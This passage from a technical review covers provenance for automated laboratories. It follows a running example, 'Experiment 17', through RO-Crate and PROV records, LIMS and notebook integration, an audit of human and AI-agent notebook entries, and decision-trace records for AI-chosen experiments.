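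The *Process Run Crate*, a profile of Workflow Run RO-Crate, best suits a campaign with no workflow fixed in advance. It is for what the Workflow Run RO-Crate group calls an implicit workflow, where a person or a script runs one tool after another. The files show the order of the actions, because the output of one is the input of the next. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about its AI research assistant, which can choose its next steps as it goes, so its record has to follow those choices. The profile's weakness is that a crate still conforms when an action is missing from the middle of the chain.

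### Experiment 17 as a crate

The main entries for Experiment 17 could look like this, leaving out the header and the entries for the scientist, the proposal and the equipment:

```
{ "@id": "#accept17", "@type": "CreateAction",
  "agent": {"@id": "#scientist"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "#ai_agent"},
  "object": {"@id": "proposal17.json"},
  "result": {"@id": "order17.json"} },

{ "@id": "#run17", "@type": "CreateAction",
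  "agent": {"@id": "#scientist"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "#robot"},
  "object": {"@id": "order17.json"},
  "result": [{"@id": "#vial17"}, {"@id": "readings17.csv"}] },

{ "@id": "#measure17", "@type": "CreateAction",
  "agent": {"@id": "#scientist"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "#analyser"},
  "object": {"@id": "#vial17"},
  "result": {"@id": "yield17.csv"} },

{ "@id": "order17.json", "@type": "File",
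  "description": "Instructions: 50 µL catalyst stock, 80 °C" },
{ "@id": "readings17.csv", "@type": "File",
  "description": "Delivered 44 µL, reached 76 °C" },
{ "@id": "yield17.csv", "@type": "File",
  "description": "Yield 62%" },
{ "@id": "#vial17", "@type": "IndividualProduct",
  "identifier": "barcode on the vial" },
{ "@id": "#ai_agent", "@type": "SoftwareApplication",
  "softwareVersion": "model and version" }
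```

The descriptions are meant for people to read, so if the laboratory wants software to compare 50 with 44, it should also store each number as a `PropertyValue`, the Schema.org type for a named value.

The vial cannot go in the folder, so it has a contextual entry with a barcode. RO-Crate's *Detailing provenance of entities* has a similar example of a drone scanning a cave, where the cave is the object of the action, the drone is the instrument, and two data files are the results. The narrower Process Run Crate profile recommends that inputs and outputs be files, datasets or values and that the instrument be software. A vial and a robot depart from these recommendations but don't violate a strict requirement. Software written for the profile may still not handle them correctly.

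The AI agent appears as an instrument because the profile recommends a person or an organisation as the `agent`. A reader could easily take `accept17` to mean that the scientist accepted the proposal herself, using a tool.

None of the three actions has a status. Under the profile, readers should assume that an action without one succeeded. This default is convenient for a finished calculation but risky for a robot, because if the robot's software crashes before recording a failure, readers may take the run for a success. A laboratory would do better to record every action's status and treat a missing one as unknown.

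### When the plan changes during the campaign

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) distinguishes workflows in which a model picks from a limited set of next steps from those in which it repeatedly creates, cancels or changes tasks. The second kind is harder to record because the final plan may differ from the initial one.

Suppose that after Experiment 17 the AI agent adds a step to dry the solvent. If the laboratory overwrites the workflow file, anyone who compares Experiment 17 with the workflow will conclude that the robot skipped the drying step. The laboratory should keep both versions and link each run to the version it followed. RO-Crate recommends recording such an edit as an action with the old file as its object and the new file as its result. In ProvONE, a `wasDerivedFrom` statement can connect the two versions. A Workflow Run Crate has only one main workflow,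 so the laboratory would probably need a separate crate for each version.

COMPSs, a supercomputing system, builds each workflow while the application runs, so there is no workflow file beforehand. Leo and colleagues explain that its crates list the application's starting program as the workflow, leave out the formal parameters, and add the inputs and outputs that the system detected. A self-driving laboratory could list its orchestrator's main program in the same way. The crate would then identify the code that ran the loop, but that code might be the same for every experiment, in which case it wouldn't show why the seventeenth used 80 °C.

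When a model makes the choice, Alnasir wants the decision record to include at least the model version, the state of its inputs, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. A crate can hold files with all of this, but none of the three profiles requires them.

### Data too large to pack

A laboratory might have video of every robot run, which would be far too much to copy into a folder. RO-Crate's *Data Entities* lets the description point to a file on the web instead. The address should lead directly to the file rather than to a page about it, and the entry should include the date someone last accessed the file, because files on the web can change.

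That date does not show whether the video has changed. A hash, a short code computed from the data, would help because it almost certainly changes if the data change. RO-Crate allows any of Schema.org's properties for media files, including one for a hash, but does not require a hash for ordinary data files.

It also helps to split the record into one crate per experiment, plus a campaign crate that refers to them without repeating their contents. Describing where everything ran is harder. In Leo and colleagues' paper, the developers of StreamFlow, a system that spreads workflows across several computing sites, report that the most detailed profile has no standard way to list the locations involved in a run. As a stopgap, they put StreamFlow's own configuration file in the crate, but other software needs a special plug-in to interpret it. A laboratory with its robot in one building and its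 optimizer in a commercial data centre would face the same problem.

### Moving notebook entries with .eln files

Researchers sometimes need to move entries from one ELN to another, for example when a collaborator uses different software. A group of notebook developers, the ELN Consortium, created the .eln format for this purpose. An .eln file is a ZIP archive whose single top-level folder is an RO-Crate. Each notebook entry is a dataset with a title, text, author, dates and attached files. The receiving notebook reads the crate's description, creates a matching entry, and attaches the files. Version 1.2 of RO-Crate added a note on notebook implementations, according to its changelog, *APPENDIX*.

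The format works best for things that most notebooks have in common. If the entry for Experiment 17 stores the model version in a custom field, the new notebook may import it as plain text or drop it. The edit history is a bigger concern for an auditor. An .eln file can contain the 62% without any record that somebody changed it last week, and the new notebook's audit trail starts only at the import, so the laboratory should keep the original trail as well.

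### Use outside computing

The workflow profiles are still used mostly for computational work. Workflow Run RO-Crate lists eight implementations, all of which record or convert runs of computational workflows. Leo and colleagues' tool runcrate reads a crate, recovers the inputs and reruns the workflow, and the team used it to repeat an analysis of digital pathology images. Repeating Experiment 17 from a crate would also require a robot and fresh catalyst.

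*Fusion of computational and experimental provenance in RO-Crate* (Ott, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest move towards physical laboratories. Biologists often describe laboratory work with the ISA (Investigation, Study, Assay) framework, which links source materials to results through a series of processes. The paper's profile gives computational records ISA types as well, so a workflow is both a `ComputationalWorkflow` and a `LabProtocol`, and a run is both a `CreateAction` and a `LabProcess`. One query can then find, for example, every analysis with a certain setting that used samples from a certain assay.

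This would suit Experiment 17, where the path to the yield goes through a robot, a vial and a calculation. But the profile is mainly for annotating computational analyses, and its proof of concept exported a data-analysis workflow and its run to WorkflowHub, a public registry. WorkflowHub can store the ISA annotations but does not yet use them. The test shows that the two kinds of record can be packaged together, but it did not involve a robot whose actions differed from its instructions.

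### What PROV loses in RO-Crate

An RO-Crate action corresponds roughly to a PROV activity, with `object` for what it used and `result` for what it generated. Leo and colleagues published a mapping between their profiles and PROV. Several of the statements about Experiment 17 do not survive a conversion that uses only the profiles' terms:

| In PROV | Nearest equivalent in the profiles | What is lost |
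|---|---|---|
| The AI agent acted on the scientist's behalf | Scientist as `agent`, AI agent as `instrument` | The delegation |
| The instructions derive from the proposal | The two files as input and output of one action | Which input affected which output |
| Splitting the vial used it up | An action with the vial as its input | That the vial no longer exists |
| An error triggered the second attempt | A failed action and a later one | The link between them |
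| The robot's account is a bundle with its own source | A separate file or crate | The source of each statement, if someone merges the accounts |

PROV also allows a separate time for each use and each output, while an action has only a start time and an end time. Some of these gaps have partial fixes. For instance, Schema.org's `isBasedOn` property can link a file to its source.

The conversion also has benefits. Unlike PROV, RO-Crate has standard terms for a failed action and its error message. It also has standard terms for practical details such as licences and file formats.

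A laboratory can avoid the losses by putting the full PROV record in the crate as another file. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) included this option in its plans for the profiles. The crate's own description then serves as a summary of the PROV record. But the two accounts of a run can disagree, and more files mean more work for software. Leo and colleagues saw the second problem with CWLProv, an earlier format that packaged workflow files with detailed PROV records. Its mixture of metadata files was complicated to write and read, and it required so much detail from workflow software that only one system supported it by 2024.

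## Connecting laboratory notebooks and LIMS to robots and agents

PROV and RO-Crate can describe how the parts of a record fit together, but the laboratory's software has to preserve those connections while the experiment runs. The parts usually start out in separate systems, and much of the surrounding detail is never recorded in any of them. *UniLabOS* (2025), which proposes an operating system for autonomous laboratories, notes that device configurations, calibration states and environmental conditions often end up in unstructured notes or are lost.

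### Experiment 17 from sample to notebook

The LIMS registers an empty vial and gives it a permanent sample identifier, which a printer puts on the vial as a barcode. The AI agent's instructions go into the LIMS as a work order, which is a request for a job on that vial. The orchestrator turns the work order into a run, the robot carries it out, and an analyser measures the product and writes a data file. A program extracts a number from the file and calculates the yield, and the notebook entry lists the yield as 62%.

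At each handover, at least one identifier has to travel with the information:

| Handover | Identifier that must survive | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent to LIMS | Proposal | Nobody can tell which proposal led to the work order |
| LIMS to orchestrator | Work order and sample | An order sent twice looks like two experiments |
| Orchestrator to robot | Run and sample | The 44 µL and 76 °C could belong to any vial |
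| Robot to analyser | Sample, or aliquot if the robot split it | The 62% could have come from vial 16 |
| Analyser to extraction program | Data file and measurement | A later file with the same name could take its place |
| Extraction program to notebook | Data file and program version | Nobody can recalculate the 62% |

A sample identifier alone cannot show which measurement a record refers to, because a laboratory may measure the same vial twice. A run identifier alone cannot show which sample was measured if the run included several. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the A-Lab in Berkeley, where one heating task can take up to eight samples. The task's identifier alone would not show which of them a measurement came from.

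*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, also proposes attaching the calibration state and the protocol, device and analysis versions to each operation. In its acceptance test, a reader picks one specimen, follows it through every operation, and checks whether each command was only acknowledged, physically verified or left unresolved. In Experiment 17, a "done" message from the pipette would only acknowledge the command, while a balance reading consistent with 44 µL would physically verify it.

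### Keeping track of the sample

Some of the best evidence on how often samples are mislabelled comes from genetics. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) compared donors' recorded sex with the activity of sex-specific genes in their samples. They found apparent mislabelling in 46% of the datasets but only about 2% of the samples. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* later applied a similar check to a larger collection and estimated that 2% of human samples had the wrong sex label and 52% of human studies contained at least one such sample.

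These figures probably understate the problem, since the check cannot detect a swap between two women. They also come from biomedical archives, so the error rate may be different in a laboratory where robots scan barcodes. But even if each sample independently had only a 2% chance of a wrong label, a campaign of 35 experiments would have about an even chance of containing an error. A chemist would have no equivalent of the sex-specific genes to reveal it, because vials 16 and 17 contain the same substances in slightly different amounts.

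One safeguard is to give every sample a permanent identifier. openBIS, which ETH Zurich develops, does this and combines an electronic laboratory notebook with a LIMS. Rejiba, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Defect Phase Diagrams*, adapted it for a German research centre with more than twenty groups at several institutions. In late 2022 they compared five open-source systems and found that only openBIS came reasonably close to serving as both notebook and LIMS. Researchers can print a sample's identifier as a QR code and stick it on the specimen. When someone cuts a sample into pieces, each piece gets its own record as a child of the original. The team encourages researchers to record as many intermediate samples as needed to match what physically happened.

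AlabOS also gives each sample a unique identifier, but it tracks samples mainly by position. The A-Lab has 289 positions on or in its devices, and each can hold one sample. When a robot or a person moves a sample, AlabOS updates the sample's position in its database. A sample moved to a new container keeps its identifier and takes the new container's position. After a sample leaves the laboratory, its position becomes blank but its history remains.

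Position tracking works well as long as the database records every movement. The risk of a missed movement is greatest when people intervene. By 2024 the A-Lab had run 2,818 tasks that grind a heated sample into powder, and about 4% of them had an error. Some errors stop a task completely, and operators may then have to remove or replace the affected samples by hand. If someone puts a vial back in the wrong slot, the database will misidentify it until somebody checks. A label would expose the mistake, but only if a person or a camera reads it. The A-Lab has a printer that labels vials, so it could use labels as well as position tracking.

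### Four ways to connect the systems

The simplest connection is file import: the instrument saves a file and someone uploads it to the notebook. This works even with old instruments that have no other way to share data. In Rejiba and colleagues' system, a researcher chooses the notebook entry and a parser, the program that reads the file's metadata. The researcher has to choose the parser because the file type does not reliably identify the instrument or software that wrote the file. Manufacturers also use different names for the same setting. Accelerating voltage is called "EHT" on one electron microscope, "HV" on another and "Beam.HV" on a third, and the parsers translate these into a common term. This process would not prevent a researcher from uploading the data for vial 17 to the entry for vial 16.

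Programs can avoid that manual choice by exchanging structured requests through a programming interface. AlabOS accepts experiments in JSON, a text format, and checks each submission before running it. Fei and colleagues note that the interface does not distinguish between experiments submitted by people and by AI. This is convenient for running a campaign, but the laboratory has to add the submitter's identity itself if an auditor will need it. ChemOS 2.0, an orchestrator for chemistry, also accepts JSON files, and users retrieve results by job identifier (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026, *From Prompts to Protocols*). The identifier links a request to its result, but someone still has to link the job to the vial.

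ChemOS 2.0 communicates with its components through SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory devices. Zhang and colleagues describe how SiLA 2 lists an instrument's capabilities as typed features, commands and properties that other software can discover. A shared standard saves each laboratory from writing a separate connection for every device. But *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* warns that many instruments still lack mature descriptions, versions diverge, and converting old data to a common format takes a lot of work. A connection between a notebook and another program often works only for that pair. *Accelerating discovery across scientific disciplines through reproducible workflows with AiiDAlab* (2025) describes a simulation platform that takes a molecule from the inventory of the openBIS notebook and returns the results to openBIS. The same design could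 work with another notebook, but someone would have to write the connection.

MADSci, an open-source toolkit, does more to keep identifiers together. *MADSci* (Lewis, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run as an object that links the workflows, physical resources and data involved. According to the toolkit's documentation, developers can attach campaign, experiment, workflow, step and device identifiers to a function, and any code it calls can look them up. A temperature reading can then be linked to its experiment without anyone having to remember which one was running. Tracking samples and their locations is optional, so two laboratories using MADSci may have very different records. The toolkit is still in beta, and new releases are likely to break existing connections.

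In a message stream, one program sends a message when an event occurs, and other programs respond to it. The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser in California, uses this approach. *The LCLStream Ecosystem for Multi-Institutional Dataset Exploration* (2025) explains that the LCLS electronic logbook can start an analysis when a run begins or ends, or when all the data files have reached storage. An analysis that needs the complete data should wait for the files, because a program that starts too early could read an incomplete one. Every message also needs a run identifier. Without one, a program might attach an analysis to the wrong run or process a repeated message as new data.

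If the laboratory keeps all the messages in order, it also has a history of the experiment. *In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical robot that mixes a growth medium for cells. The robot's software stores events, such as someone installing a plate, and researchers can share a copy of the complete log. The log would show what the plate should contain, but confirming its actual contents would take a chemical analysis.

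An AI agent can also work with laboratory systems by calling tools. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a program present its functions to a language model in a common format. *BaseCamp* (2026), which describes software for DNA sequencing, gives the example of an agent using MCP to retrieve information about a run from a LIMS. Angelopoulos and colleagues built more than 40 MCP tools for their orchestrator, EOS. Tools that only read information run automatically, but those that change something need a person's approval. The agent can query the database but not write to it, so it cannot alter recorded results. The team tested the system in simulated laboratories.

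*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) makes both the optimizer and the instruments available as MCP tools. A person approves each call unless they switch on automatic approval, and the software saves logs and intermediate files for every session. The tool that passes a result to the optimizer must return a single number, which the software enters beside the conditions the optimizer proposed. In Experiment 17, the optimizer would therefore receive the 62% paired with the planned conditions, even if the session's logs contained the delivered volume and the measured temperature.

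Tool calls are easy to record because they have a defined structure, but the record can include only what the designer put in the request and the reply. NIMO Controller's workflow format has optional fields for the versions of the MCP servers, and a laboratory that leaves them blank may not be able to tell later which code returned a given result. The MCP servers also have no authentication yet. Yoshikawa and Tamura recommend restricting access through a private network or an encrypted connection, but a laboratory would still need another way to establish which program made a call.

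### Tracing a file and tracing a number

These connections can record which sample a data file came from without recording which file a calculated result came from. In one example in MADSci's *Working with Data*, a script stores a mean of 42.5, a standard deviation of 1.2 and a count of 10, with the description "Statistical analysis of temperature readings". Another example stores the raw readings as a file, but the statistics record doesn't include the name of a source file. If both belonged to the same experiment, its identifier would narrow the search, but an experiment can produce many files. A laboratory using MADSci would have to add the link between the statistics and their source file itself.

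To trace a file, a reader needs to know which sample and measurement it came from, but tracing a number also requires knowing how it was calculated from the file. Suppose the analyser in Experiment 17 is a chromatograph. Its file contains several peaks, and the area of each depends on where the software sets the peak's start and end. A formula then converts the area into a yield using a calibration, which probably comes from a different file. To check the 62% yield, a reader needs the file, the version of the program that read it, the peak boundaries, and the formula with its inputs. With only the file, they might calculate a different yield and be unable to tell which one was wrong.

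### The APS ELN audit

*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how often notebooks lose this information. Penkov and Shen audited APS ELN, a notebook that people and language-model agents both use in a materials laboratory. Its records form a tree, with each specimen under the process that made it and each measurement under its specimen. Researchers attach data files to these items and enter important numbers in a separate table. At the time of the audit, each row in that table was linked to an item but had no field for a source file.

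Between March and October 2026, the notebook's log recorded 7,710 writes. The projects open to the audit contained 1,283 items, 2,676 files and 674 numeric values, or about two files per item but only one value for every two items. Seven people made most of the writes. Language-model clients made 2,043, or 26%, including 269 from a single import of the laboratory's previous notebook. The other 1,774 were 23% of all writes.

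The agents also wrote much faster, with a median gap of one or two seconds between consecutive writes, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for the regular human users. At that speed, a person is unlikely to notice a bad entry before many more follow it. The account name alone was also not enough to identify which program made a write. Some language-model writes went through Penkov's own account, and an experimental agent shared another account with the program that wrote up its sessions. The log marked writes that came through MCP, which distinguished them from manual entries.

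Penkov and Shen then traced eight studies, six written by people and two by language-model agents, from the sample to the stored numbers. In the six human studies, the tree generally kept each file with the right specimen, with exceptions such as empty placeholders where measurements should have been and screenshots in place of a raw scan. One item contained two curve fits, one with another specimen's code in its title, and nothing showed which fit the researchers had accepted.

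The six studies contained 26 stored numbers. The auditors compared them with values extracted from the attached files by the notebook's file readers, programs that extract values from instrument files. Thirteen numbers matched and four differed. The other nine could not be checked this way because no reader extracted the quantity from any attached file. For example, the reader for surface profiles reported only the total height range, so it could not confirm a film's thickness. Timestamps showed that people had typed even the 13 matching numbers by hand, and the notebook contained no link between those numbers and the files.

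In the X-ray optics studies, 11 of 14 numbers matched a file, but in the studies of coatings, etching and wear, only 2 of 12 did. One entry gave the thickness of a coating as 319.4 metres. Another recorded a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals, but the file reader later extracted 8.97 from the stored file. The file might have changed, a new version of the reader might calculate hardness differently, or the researcher might have chosen different measurement points. The notebook did not record a reader version for the number, and 62% of its files had no hash that could reveal a change.

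By contrast, the agents left the results table empty but wrote the source file's name, the job identifier and the accepted fit into the item's text for every result they reported. Every number the auditors spot-checked matched its file. One agent study had 14 input values and no results, and the other had 79 items, 397 files and no values. A person could find the source by reading the text, but a program searching the table for, say, every coating above a certain thickness would miss both studies.

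The 26 numbers are too few, and were chosen too selectively, to give an error rate for the whole notebook. The auditors chose three of the six human studies for having the largest set of records in their projects, and the other three all came from X-ray optics. A language-model agent did much of the matching under rules that Penkov had written, and he checked every row of the results. He also designed the notebook and owns the company that develops it, so he has an interest in showing that the new version solves a problem, although the audit's findings are unfavorable to the old version. The data behind the comparison are public, so others can check them.

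### Storing the source with each number

The repair gives every row in the value table a record of its source. If a file reader extracted the number, the record contains the file's identifier, the reader's name and version, and the name of the extracted quantity. The row is marked "Manual" if a person typed the number or edited an extracted one, and "Unknown" if there is no source information. Agents can now supply the same source information when they write a value, and the tool's instructions for agents are to put results in the table as well as in the text.

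Some measurements also depend on choices made during analysis. To measure the height of a coating's edge, a researcher marks one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare material in a map of the surface, and the software compares their heights. On one sample, different rectangles gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. The file and software version would not distinguish these results, so the notebook now stores the rectangles' coordinates with each result.

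Other numbers come from several measurements. A wear test slides a weighted ball back and forth over a surface and measures the groove it leaves. The notebook calculates the wear rate as

*K* = *A* / (2*FN*)

where *A* is the groove's cross-sectional area, *F* is the force on the ball and *N* is the number of cycles. Wear rate is the volume removed, divided by force and sliding distance. The volume is *A* times the length of the stroke, and the distance is 2*N* times that length because each cycle goes there and back, so the length cancels. In one test, three measurements of the groove averaged about 0.00598 mm², the force was 9.81 newtons and there were 1,000 cycles, which gives 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. The server does this calculation itself and stores the formula's version along with the five input values and their identifiers. An agent cannot simply submit a wear rate and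 label it as calculated.

With this information, the notebook can run what Penkov and Shen call a drift check. The notebook reads the stored file again with the current reader, using the saved selection if there is one, and recalculates any formulas. It then flags a number if the result, the reader's version, the file or an input has changed. The check does not show which number is right. If a new reader extracted 58% from the file for Experiment 17, the check would flag the 62%, and a chemist would have to find out why the readers gave different results. The check also relies on readers that report their versions, which 20 of the 27 public ones did.

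New entry checks look for implausible numbers, with mixed success. One compares a value with its stated uncertainty. It would have passed the coating recorded as 319.4 metres thick, because the stated uncertainty of 15.3 metres is a reasonable proportion of that value. The software would catch this mistake only if an administrator had set a maximum plausible thickness.

To test the whole system, language-model agents recorded two new studies, one on X-ray measurements of a layered coating and one on friction and wear. They attached 19 files and stored 46 numbers, 45 extracted by the notebook's readers and one calculated by the server. Every number passed the drift check. A separate script then recalculated the numbers from the raw files without using those readers. It closely reproduced 44 of them and came within about 4% and 10% for the other two, where it used a simplified method to select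 the data.

The script's results are the stronger evidence. The drift check ran on new records with the same software that had just produced them, so it was unlikely to find a difference. Passing showed that the stored links and selections worked, but it did not test how well the check would perform after a year of software updates. The agents also had written instructions and had to take every number from a reader or a formula. Nobody has measured whether agents and busy researchers will fill in the sources during months of ordinary work, or whether another laboratory would get similar results.

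Even in the test, some links were missing. The layer thicknesses in the X-ray study lead back to a file containing the curve fit. That file lists the X-ray scan used for the fit, but the notebook has no link between the two files. A program tracing a thickness would therefore stop at the fit, one step short of the measurement. The notebook also has no field for recording which of several fits the researchers accepted.

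### How other notebooks compare

Penkov and Shen looked for the same features in five other platforms:

| Platform | Link from a number to its file | Version of the extraction program | Earlier numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLabFTW 6.0.6 | No | Not found | Log has the new value only |
| openBIS 20.10.13.1 | To a dataset, which may contain several files | Not found | Logs changes |
| RSpace 2.27.0 | No | Not found | Keeps a revision for each save |
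| NOMAD 1.4.3 | For each upload entry | Platform version only | Does not keep them |
| Chemotion ELN 3.1.3 | No | Not found | Keeps full revisions |
| APS ELN 2.2 | For each value | For each value | Does not keep them |

NOMAD, a platform for materials data, comes closest to the new APS ELN. For each upload, it records the main file, the parser's name and the platform's version. It can also find uploads processed by an older version and parse them again. But if developers fix a parser without changing the platform's version number, the record will not show that older numbers came from the faulty parser.

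The auditors compared the five systems using documentation and source code, without installing and testing them. A feature marked "not found" may therefore exist in a module they did not examine. eLabFTW and RSpace have no built-in programs for extracting numbers from instrument files, so they have no extraction version to record. A laboratory could add the missing links to some of these platforms itself, for instance with custom fields for the file and program version, but it would depend on people or programs to fill them in.

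APS ELN does worse than Chemotion and openBIS at keeping a number's history. Its log shows who changed a value and when, but the new number overwrites the old one. If someone changed the yield of Experiment 17 from 26% to 62%, an auditor would see that the yield had been edited but not what it had been. If a file reader had extracted the original 26%, the notebook would still record which reader was used, and the auditor might be able to recover the number by rerunning the reader on the stored file, but a number typed by a person would be lost.

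## Recording why an experiment was chosen

A notebook that traces the 62% back to its file and its vial may still not record why anyone ran the reaction at 80 °C. Penkov and Shen found a similar gap in APS ELN. When several curve fits describe the same data, someone has to accept one of them, but only one of the eight studies Penkov and Shen traced included the reason for that choice, in text written by a language-model agent.

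### Decision records, logs and later explanations

A decision record has to give the reasons for a choice, written down when the choice was made. Laboratories often have other records that seem to serve the same purpose.

An execution log lists the tasks that software ran. For Experiment 17, it would show that the optimizer returned a proposal, the AI agent sent instructions and the robot started work. Alnasir points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why the workflow ran B instead of C. An instrument log, which records values such as 44 µL and 76 °C, contains even less about the reason. The robot would have produced the same log if the scientist had typed in the instructions herself.

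Someone who explains the choice of an experiment afterwards already knows the result, which can distort the explanation. After a record yield, a chemist might remember that the optimizer picked 80 °C because it was the most promising temperature, when it was picked because nobody had tried anything similar.

Later accounts can also contain mistakes. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a system that tests hypotheses about yeast. One hypothesis, that the compound aminoadipate protects cells from formic acid, came from the data on an earlier hypothesis. In the main text they name the third hypothesis as the source, but in a table and a figure caption they name the fourth. The main text is probably right, because the third hypothesis concerned formic acid and the fourth concerned acetic acid. A stored link from the new hypothesis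 to the data behind it would show which is correct.

### Sample, instrument and decision traces

Kalinin and colleagues propose keeping three linked histories, called traces. The sample trace records a specimen and everything that changes it. The instrument trace records the instrument's actions and condition. The decision trace records the choices, by people or programs, that determined what happened next. In Experiment 17, the vial's history belongs to the sample trace, the 44 µL and 76 °C to the instrument trace, and the proposal and its acceptance to the decision trace.

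The three histories change at different rates. A specimen may stay the same for weeks while the instrument performs thousands of operations, and one decision may govern a whole project. Kalinin and colleagues therefore want to link the traces rather than fit them to a single timescale.

Without those links, a choice can be hard to interpret. In scanning probe microscopy, the same setting has a different physical effect if the tip has changed, so an adjustment that looks reckless may have been a sensible response to a worn tip. The sample trace matters too, because heating a specimen can change its properties without changing its label, and earlier measurements may then be poor evidence for the next choice.

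### The decision object, field by field

For experiments under AI control, Kalinin and colleagues write the record of the decision at time *t* as

*D<sub>t</sub>* = {*G<sub>t</sub>*, *E<sub>t</sub>*, *R<sub>t</sub>*, 𝒜<sub>t</sub>, *U<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *τ<sub>t</sub>*, override, outcome}

Experiment 17 needs two of these objects because the optimizer and the AI agent each made a choice.

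| Field | Optimizer's proposal | AI agent's acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, *G* | Raise the yield | Raise the yield within the scientist's limits |
| Evidence, *E* | Sixteen earlier results, the best of them 60% | The proposal, and anything else the agent read |
| Reward, *R* | Measured yield | Measured yield, plus any instructions for judging proposals |
| Candidate actions, 𝒜 | Every permitted combination of volume and temperature | Accept, change, reject or ask a person |
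| Uncertainty or utility, *U* | Predicted yield, uncertainty and score of the candidates | "None calculated", unless the agent ran a calculation |
| Chosen action, *a* | 50 µL at 80 °C | Accept, and send to the robot |
| Latency, *τ* | Time from request to proposal | Time from proposal to instructions |
| Override | None | None |
| Outcome | Accepted | 62%, at 44 µL and 76 °C |

The goal, which is what the scientist wants, is easily confused with the reward, which is the number the software uses to judge progress towards that goal. In Liu and colleagues' dye reactions, for example, the amount of starting material used up would have been a poor reward. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) adds that the reward must be reproducible, which requires the calibration and processing steps used to calculate it. For Experiment 17, these are the details needed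 to recalculate a yield from the analyser's file.

The evidence should include the remaining budget. With one experiment left, it makes sense to choose the conditions most likely to give a high yield, but with thirty left, an uncertain choice may be better because the optimizer can use the result in later choices. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes a system whose AI agents share a state containing the task, the measurement history, previous decisions, known limitations and the remaining budget. If the laboratory saved a copy of that state before every choice, it would have much of a decision record without extra work.

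The candidates and their scores explain why the software chose one experiment over the others. They are easy to lose because the software no longer needs them after making its choice. The data needed to reproduce an optimizer's scores depend on its model. An AI agent's stated reason is hard to judge without the agent's prompt.

Latency shows whether the instrument or the software was waiting for the other. It can also reveal a choice based on old information, if new results arrived while the AI agent was still considering the proposal.

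The formula leaves out several things an auditor would need. In their text, Kalinin and colleagues also ask for the result of safety filtering, such as a check that 80 °C is within the heater's limit, and want rejected actions logged as well as executed ones. Luthra and colleagues want the record to show who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action. A laboratory could add fields for these and for the model version.

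The laboratory should store every entry up to and including the chosen action before the robot starts, or the record becomes another explanation written afterwards. It can only add the outcome later, and Kalinin and colleagues expect people's judgement of the outcome's value to keep changing, for instance when a forgotten measurement turns out to be useful in a later project. An empty override field could mean that nobody intervened or that nobody recorded the intervention, so the software should write "none" when there was no override.

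### What an ordinary archive can reveal

Most laboratories have no decision traces, so Kalinin and colleagues tested how much they could recover from files that a microscope saves anyway. Their archive of 118,298 records ran from 2023 to 2026. They treated any gap of more than an hour as the end of a session, which gave 1,223 sessions. They then compared consecutive files to see what had changed.

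They recovered a good deal about what the instrument had done, including how often and by how much operators changed the settings. They also found 359 points at which the probe or its calibration had probably changed, although no file identified the probe.

Because so few of the records identified a material, even simple trends are hard to explain. The laboratory tended to study one material for weeks or months before moving to another. If operators started using gentler settings one spring, they might have become more careful or switched to a more delicate material.

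Since the files did not identify the controller either, the team inferred it from timing. They classified a session as automated if at least half of its measurements came in long, regularly timed runs and the settings changed in no more than 40% of steps, and as manual otherwise. This should identify a simple script, but an AI agent that changed the settings often and had variable response times could easily be classified as manual.

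The team then examined 39,704 measurements from 604 sessions that they had classified as manual. Retries, the repeated images with changed settings, made up 18.8% of these measurements but took nearly a third of the measuring time, more than any other type of action. Kalinin and colleagues interpreted each retry as an unexplained judgement about quality.

That reading is plausible, but some retries may have been planned comparisons. In a related analysis that also covered automated sessions, nearly half of the recorded setting changes between images of the same area came from regular switching among a few combinations. An operator running such a series might have been satisfied with every image.

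What operators did after a retry is also hard to interpret. In 33% of cases the operator moved to another spot, which Kalinin and colleagues take as a sign that the operator had failed to fix the image and given up. But they also found that 90% of all moves led straight to spectroscopy, a measurement of the material's response at a point, and they describe moving as a way of getting into position for it. A move after a retry could therefore mean that the operator had given up on the image, or that the image was now good enough to show where to measure. A one-word reason recorded at the time would distinguish the two.

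Operations that left no file are missing from the archive, including adjustments made without saving an image and many failures. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* argues for recording failed and unsaved operations because they take up time and influence the next decision. An operator who has failed three times to get a clear image has a good reason to move on, but the archive may not show that reason.

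### Adam, Eve and ESCALATE

Some automated laboratories kept formal records of their reasons for choosing experiments long before language models could run them. Adam, a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University in Wales, investigated which yeast genes encode particular enzymes. It generated hypotheses, designed and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, wanted Adam's records to show why an experiment was done as well as how.

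Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011), in *Representation of research hypotheses*, explain how this worked for a gene called YER152C. Adam stored its hypothesis as a logical statement:

```
encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)
```

The second term is the code for a class of enzymes. Adam also stored the opposite hypothesis, that the gene does not encode such an enzyme. It then worked out a testable consequence, that adding certain nutrients would affect yeast without the gene differently from normal yeast. Adam chose experiments based on their costs and the probability of each hypothesis, aiming to minimise the expected cost of eliminating all but one hypothesis. It used approximate methods because the exact calculation was too hard.

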